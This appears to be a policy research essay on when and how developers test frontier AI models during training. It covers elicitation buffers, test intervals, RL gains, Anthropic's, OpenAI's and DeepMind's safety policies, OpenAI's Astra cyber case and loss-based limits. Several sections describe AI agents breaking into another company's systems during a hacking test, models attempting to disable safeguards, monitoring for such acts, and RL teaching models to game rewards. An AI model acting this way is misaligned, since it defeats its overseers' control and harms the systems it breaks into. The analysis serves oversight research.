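Under-elicitation does no harm if the developer set the warning level on checkpoints that understated their ability by the same factor. Suppose it gives the same short fine-tuning probe to checkpoints of earlier models and, by comparing them with fully fine-tuned copies, finds that each one looks as if it had half its effective compute. It can then put the alarm at the result that a model with a real effective compute of $D/6$ gets after the probe, which looks like $D/12$. If $u_0$ is the factor for the earlier checkpoints, the condition becomes

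$$I \times g \times \frac{u}{u_0} \le B$$

When both factors are 2, the left side returns to 4. It rises to 8 again if the new checkpoint understates its compute fourfold and the earlier ones twofold. This correction doesn't apply to a warning level taken from the scores of finished models, because $u_0$ is then close to 1.

Evidence suggests that the factor changes as pretraining continues. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved on one try rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, and the line was steeper for models with more pretraining tokens. They found the same pattern in a mathematics model with one billion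 weights, using checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) offers theoretical support, since fine-tuning in its model converges exponentially faster when the skills from pretraining are better.

If a probe leaves out RL, it may therefore miss more on a late checkpoint than on an early one, and more on a new model than on the weaker ones used to set the alarm. That would push $u/u_0$ above 1. Shen and colleagues measured gains in puzzle scores, not in compute, so their results don't give a value for this ratio. But they found that pretraining loss was a good predictor of the score after a given amount of RL. A developer could use that relationship to correct the alarm for each checkpoint, at least on tasks where it has already run RL on other models.

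Converting a sixfold buffer into a pass mark is also difficult. Anthropic "aimed" for a factor of six, but its evaluation protocol does not explain how staff would check that a test triggers at a sixth of $D$ rather than a third. Nobody has the curve needed for this conversion on tasks that every current model fails.

### What post-training is worth in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the compute-equivalent gain of various improvements made after pretraining. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement with extra pretraining instead.

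They ran no experiments and worked from published results. In one study, a new way of training a program that checks mathematical solutions raised the score by 8 points. A model with 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gain is

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The estimates for most of the other techniques are only lower bounds, each from a case in which a smaller model with the improvement beat a larger one without it.

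| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | same |
| Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
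| Agent software that searches through possible actions | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | same |
| Fine-tuning and RL on human instructions and ratings | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.3% | same |

Each of these techniques produced a gain of at least 5 on some test, more than three times the margin that the 2023 scheme leaves. But the largest figures don't mean much, because a gain looks enormous when extra pretraining barely helps on the test, and researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does best. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test when they applied the straight-line method to the cleaned scientific text combined with majority voting, and they considered some of these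 estimates implausibly high. They also expected diminishing returns when a developer combines several techniques for the same task. Even so, they concluded that developers should treat a measured capability as a lower bound, so they endorsed a safety buffer.

Their review predates reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, made a similar estimate for these models. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute, then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, the first reasoning model. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its compute to match o1. Across tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value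 of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

These estimates depend on guesses about which model came from which. They also combine the effects of better training and longer answers. For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to each, so training would account for a factor of about 3 in a tenfold gain. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes a larger share to longer answers. On the hardest level of MATH, RL added 6 percentage points at a fixed answer length, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. A mid-run test that limits the length of answers can therefore miss most of the improvement that RL makes possible.

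The buffer has to cover only the part of the gain that the test fails to bring out. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, and a 1.5-fold buffer covers about 0.6 of a doubling, so the test has to bring out the remaining 2.7 or so, roughly 82% of the gain. The last column of the next table allows for a third more growth during the test, as in a month-long test halfway through a six-month run.

| What full post-training is worth | Share the test must bring out, run paused | Share if the run continues |
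|---|---|---|
| 5 times the compute | 75% | 93% |
| 10 times | 82% | 95% |
| 20 times | 86% | 96% |
| 100 times | 91% | 97% |

A short probe on general instructions is unlikely to elicit nearly all of a model's ability on a task that needs long reasoning. The 2023 buffer was therefore wide enough if testers had elicited nearly all of a checkpoint's capabilities, or if they had set the warning level using equally unprepared checkpoints. It was too narrow for comparing a base model with a threshold meant for finished models.

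### How often to test

Anthropic explained why the buffer should be larger than the interval, but its protocol gives no reason for choosing four. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post by an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, soon led a reader to ask why the company had picked that number. The reader worried that a model with three times GPT-4's training compute could go untested during training.

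Testing at fourfold intervals of effective compute can leave a large gap within a single run. If the last test is on the finished model, the two before it fall after a sixteenth and a quarter of the tokens. Three quarters of the training, including the learning-rate decay and the mid-training stage, takes place between the last two tests. If the whole run uses less than four times the effective compute of the last model tested, the interval doesn't require a mid-run test.

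Testing more often leaves more room for error, but the number of tests rises quickly.

| Interval | Tests per hundredfold growth in effective compute | Room for $g \times u$ with a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2 |
| 2 times | 6.6 | 3 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 4 |

Shortening the test interval from fourfold to twofold doubles both the room for error and the number of tests. The room for error can't exceed the buffer, so a test that understates the model tenfold will fail at any interval. With an error that large, better fine-tuning helps more than testing more often.

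A developer can save tests by spacing them according to the last result. If that result suggested an effective compute of $C$, the next test has to come before growth by a factor of

$$I = \frac{D}{C \times g \times u}$$

Suppose $g$ is 1.2 and $u$ is 3. If a result looks like $D/48$, the next test can wait for thirteenfold growth. If it looks like $D/12$, the next test is due after 3.3-fold growth, and if it is just below the warning level, after 1.7-fold growth. Tests become more frequent only as the danger gets closer. Anthropic considered something similar when it wrote that higher safety levels might call for a test at every doubling, or for a wider buffer. The rule's weakness is that the developer has to know $C$ relative to $D$, which is impossible while the scores are still zero.

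Widening the buffer avoids extra tests but sets off the alarm earlier. With a fourfold interval, a $g$ of 1.33 and a $u$ of 3, the buffer would have to be sixteenfold. If a developer's effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer sets off the alarm about 10 months before the danger, and a sixteenfold buffer about 15 months before. The developer would therefore have to pause, or have its safeguards ready, about five months sooner. The tests would also have to work on models with a sixteenth of the dangerous amount of effective compute, and many of those models may still score zero.

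### Why a calendar is needed too

A model can become more capable after its training ends, such as when someone finds a better prompt, builds better agent software or devises a better way to fine-tune it. An interval based on pretraining compute would not prompt a new test in these cases, so in 2023 Anthropic also promised to test every three months to track improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a later test showed that a model already on sale had reached the threshold, the company would stop offering it to new customers and review existing uses. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

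A three-month rule could also close part of the gap within a run. If it applied to models still in training, which the wording leaves unclear, a six-month run would include a test at the halfway point. Compute could then only double before the next test, leaving a factor of 3 for everything else.

In 2024 Anthropic changed the period to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company explained that testing every three months had left teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. The commentary accepts six months for now but argues that it will be too long once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster. It would prefer tests of the final model before release, but acknowledges that these delay the release and give companies a reason to rush the tests.

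A weak test repeated every three months can miss the same ability each time, because its errors are not independent. But a thorough test loses value as methods improve. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a growing share of progress comes from sources other than the base model. They distinguish gains from more computation per answer, from software and fine-tuning for a narrow use, and from restricted assets such as classified data. Testers can try the first two kinds themselves, though not every version that outsiders will invent. Developers usually can't access the restricted assets, so testing more often would not show what a model could do with them.

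### Why RL does not fit a compute interval

RL can greatly increase capability while adding little to total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training that produced o1 increased operations by less than a fifth but improved performance on GPQA as much as a ninefold increase in compute would have. A developer that tested after each fourfold increase in operations would not have come near the next test. The loss on a test set would not reliably show the gain either, because RL trains a model to solve problems rather than predict text.

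Total training compute can fall from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. A rule that requires a test after each set increase in raw compute would not have required one for GPT-5.

Measuring effective compute through task scores would capture the gain, but its measured size would depend on the task. Epoch AI found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests it examined. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA. If a developer averaged over many subjects, measured effective compute could rise less than fourfold while the model's ability in one dangerous subject rose much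 further.

Counting only the compute spent on RL is not a good substitute. *How well does RL scale* estimates that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and that this improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens per answer. Testing after every fourfold increase in RL compute would require several tests in quick succession early in RL, when the total is small. Later in RL, a fourfold interval can be too wide. For example, Olmo 3 gained 5.6 points on AIME 2025 when AI2 roughly tripled the length of its RL.

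During RL, it makes more sense to time full evaluations according to changes in the model's scores. A model at this stage already follows instructions and uses tools, so a developer can run a set of harmless tasks in the relevant subjects every few days without a separate round of fine-tuning. The developer would run a full evaluation whenever the score had risen by more than a set number of points since the last one. There would also be a maximum time between full evaluations, in case the harmless tasks fail to track some abilities.

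## What developers' rules require during training, and what developers have done

Anthropic's 2023 policy tied testing to how much a model had grown, even if its training was unfinished. Most rules developers have written since then tie testing to deployment, when customers or the company's own staff start using a model. Developers may still test checkpoints, but their published rules seldom set a schedule for it.

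### How Anthropic's duty to test changed

Anthropic had trouble following its first rules, and in October 2024 it listed where it had fallen short during the first year. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. In one subject, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. They had no way to predict it with confidence, so they relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

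Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It accepted the missing buffer because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time. That is a weak reason, since a buffer matters most when capabilities stop improving smoothly.

The 2024 version of the policy dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance for elicitation. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Staff instead had to match the effort they expected from attackers and informally estimate how much better the model would do by the next round.

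Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this approach. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had assessed in full. Either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation was enough to qualify. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment. Any other model needed no further testing.

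In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having reached the threshold. For a model just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

Version 2.2 also barred Anthropic from training another model with "comparable or greater capabilities" if an existing model needed ASL-3 security that the company could not provide immediately. Anthropic would compare the model in pretraining with the existing one, and pause training if the new model had at least as much effective compute. Training could resume once the security was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient.

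The comparison is simple because the restricted model is the reference, and nobody has to test the new one on weapons or hacking. But it leaves no margin, and it compares an unfinished model with a finished one. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, a high learning rate raised the loss by about 0.04. By the same formula, a new run of that size would need about 3.8 trillion tokens to match the loss of a finished model trained on 1.4 trillion. Anthropic could have avoided most of this error by decaying a copy of the new checkpoint first, or by using the restricted model's own checkpoint from before its decay, but the clause doesn't require either step.

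### What remains in Anthropic's 2026 policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this scheme, including the general promise to pause. The new policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to describe its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains.

Under Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since July 2026, these reports cover every publicly deployed model. They also cover any model that only staff use and that poses much greater risks than earlier ones, either through automated research or because it might act against its developers' intentions. This includes at least any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds than the others, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

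Anthropic's policy sets no interval, in compute or in time, for testing a model that is still in training. Suppose a six-month run starts in January, and by the end of March the checkpoint is dangerously good at AI research. Staff start using the finished model in July, and on 1 August Anthropic determines that it poses much greater risks than its predecessors. The analysis of those risks is due by the end of August, five months after a thief could first have stolen a checkpoint with that ability. The delay could be even longer for a model that can help with biological weapons, because the policy requires a separate analysis of that risk only when Anthropic deploys the model publicly.

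Some duties still depend on knowing what an unfinished model can do. Anthropic promises to delay development of a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research) if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. To keep this promise, Anthropic has to recognise such a model in time, but the policy sets no date or stage by which it must check.

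Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research. This is a reason not to promise to pause even if others don't, but it gives much less reason to drop scheduled tests, because a company can test a checkpoint, tighten its security and keep training.

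Anthropic has sometimes tested more often than its rules required. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with that model in May 2025, described tests on several snapshots from different points in training, including versions without harmlessness training. Those versions had already learned to follow instructions, so testing them avoided the main problems of testing a base model, but the tests came late in the run. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring during training and on a review before internal deployment. It lists among its limitations that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A review before internal deployment protects against misuse by staff and harmful actions by the model, but comes too late to prevent the theft of an earlier checkpoint.

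### Other developers and the European code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began by setting intervals between tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If the last test is on the finished model and effective compute grows in proportion to training tokens, the previous test comes halfway through the run under OpenAI's rule, a quarter of the way through under Anthropic's, and a sixth of the way through under Google DeepMind's.

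METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit that introduced the idea of such policies, found that developers typically planned to evaluate models during training and both before and after deployment. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy dropped its fixed numbers for how often to test and instead called for regular testing. The second version of OpenAI's framework, published two months later, also dropped such numbers and defined its scope mainly by deployments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by Californian and EU law, applies to externally deployed models, and to internal models only in some cases, when the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

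OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps one rule that applies before training ends. A model that reaches Critical, the framework's highest capability level, needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore has to look for Critical capabilities in unfinished models, but it can decide when to do so.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to a general duty to test during training. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations of their riskiest models at trigger points throughout each model's lifecycle. They choose these points and have to justify them. The code lists training compute and stages of development as possible criteria. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the code's full standard, which includes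 proper elicitation. A developer could therefore comply by running an automated test on a checkpoint without fine-tuning it, and such tests tend to miss abilities.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the training of its most advanced models, partly because of tests on Astra, a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It based this judgement on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments.

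A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

By 1 September the company had more evidence and classified Astra as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included information about those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws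 while doing it. In expert-led trials, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI's first announcement came 25 days before this classification, and the company was right not to wait for certainty.

The company's decisions about training were also a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures that followed, and *Path to Astra* adds the later dates.

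| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or resumed |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work case by case |
| In the following weeks | Paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training |
| 18 August | Still held its largest planned RL run, while smaller runs continued |
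| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security and safety requirements |
| 1 September | Still held some smaller experimental runs |

Neither post states how far through its training Astra was. The tests required it to use tools over many steps, and the pause affected RL, so Astra was well past general pretraining. The larger runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra. The case is therefore little evidence on whether testing a half-pretrained base model can give a useful warning.

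It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the evaluations caused. *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a way to harden the training systems after the Hugging Face incident. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns, and notes that six months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause.

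OpenAI's warning came when the model was at or near the threshold, so the company did not have the lead time that a safety buffer is meant to give. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as one level below Critical, but it had to build part of its protection after the model may already have had the capability.

### Watching the run instead of testing at intervals

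A model that uses tools during RL can do harm before anyone tests it, so OpenAI expanded its continuous monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to disable safeguards.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something concerning. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, starting 7 August.

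Monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to produce their output. If producing attempts takes half of an RL run's compute, the run needs about 10% more compute in total. Monitoring detects harmful actions, so capability tests are still necessary to detect a model that could build an attack but has no occasion to do so during training.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also lists checkpoint encryption and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. Encryption is particularly relevant to unfinished models because, if a company encrypts every checkpoint, the security of the weights does not depend on whether tests have correctly measured the model's capabilities.

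CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, delaying it by at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with them by then. The company attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on its successors.

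Delaying the start of training makes a pause partway through less likely to be needed, but the company has to decide with even less information because there is no checkpoint to test. The 14-day wait comes after training, when the company can test the finished model properly.

### The proposal for a limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. They could track perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, throughout pretraining. Pachocki made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

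Pachocki reports that the loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major capabilities to emerge at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would reach about 50% in the range he describes.

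With a loss limit, a developer can check an unfinished model at any checkpoint without fine-tuning it, and nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for. But the agreement would have to specify how to treat the learning rate. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a checkpoint with a high learning rate has a loss of 0.73. If decaying the learning rate lowers the loss by 0.04, as in the earlier example with a much smaller model, the run finishes at 0.69, below the limit, even though the developer had seen only permitted values before the decay. Applying the limit to decayed copies would avoid this.

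The more serious weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that the loss does not reflect gains from reasoning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on RL. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the figures. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

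| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A developer in the middle of pretraining can therefore use the loss to judge what kind of base model it will have, but not how much RL will add.

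Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A rule that applied only above that amount would not cover them. He warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in undesirable ways.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its capabilities. They still consider the limit better than nothing, and harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it at least uses a concrete number. They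 would use it alongside other measures. Kaplan's alternatives include capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

### Letting outsiders assess a whole run

An outside tester with only the finished model can't tell whether it was already dangerous halfway through training, or whether the company checked before continuing. That requires the saved checkpoints, details of the fine-tuning before each test, all the scores and the record of who decided to continue. In its own 2024 review, Anthropic found missing elicitation and an untested buffer, which an outsider with only the final scores would probably not have noticed.

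*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI improves itself, a slower pace of development overall, and embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with "employee-like access", which would let them follow a training run from the first forecast to the finished model and ask for tests the company had not planned. Anthropic has begun working with some.

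Anthropic's policy requires narrower reviews. An outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one. The reviewers assess the company's account and may ask questions, but the policy does not entitle them to test checkpoints. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not judge the outcomes.

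One objection to assessing whole runs is cost, since full post-training of several checkpoints is already expensive and an outside team that repeated everything would double the expense. Evaluators could spend far less by using the company's fine-tuned copies and repeating the preparation for only one checkpoint of their choice. Outside review can also be too slow. Anthropic asks reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, and a large part of a run can pass in that time. Evaluators present throughout the run could work faster because they would not have to start from documents.

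Developers also have secrets to protect. Pachocki hesitated to publish even a loss curve because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and the records of a whole run would reveal much more. Anthropic's policy partly solves this by letting outside reviewers see nearly everything but not publish details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Wider access also creates a security risk. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance and now guarantees it to at least 200 employees. Evaluators don't need to move the weights elsewhere, however, if they can run their tests on the company's own secured computers.

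Finding suitable evaluators may be harder. They need to know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, and they must be willing to publish an unwelcome conclusion about a company that controls their access. Anthropic selects its own reviewers, though it excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company and needs the trust's approval. It also acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the company's goodwill, and a regulator could then choose them.
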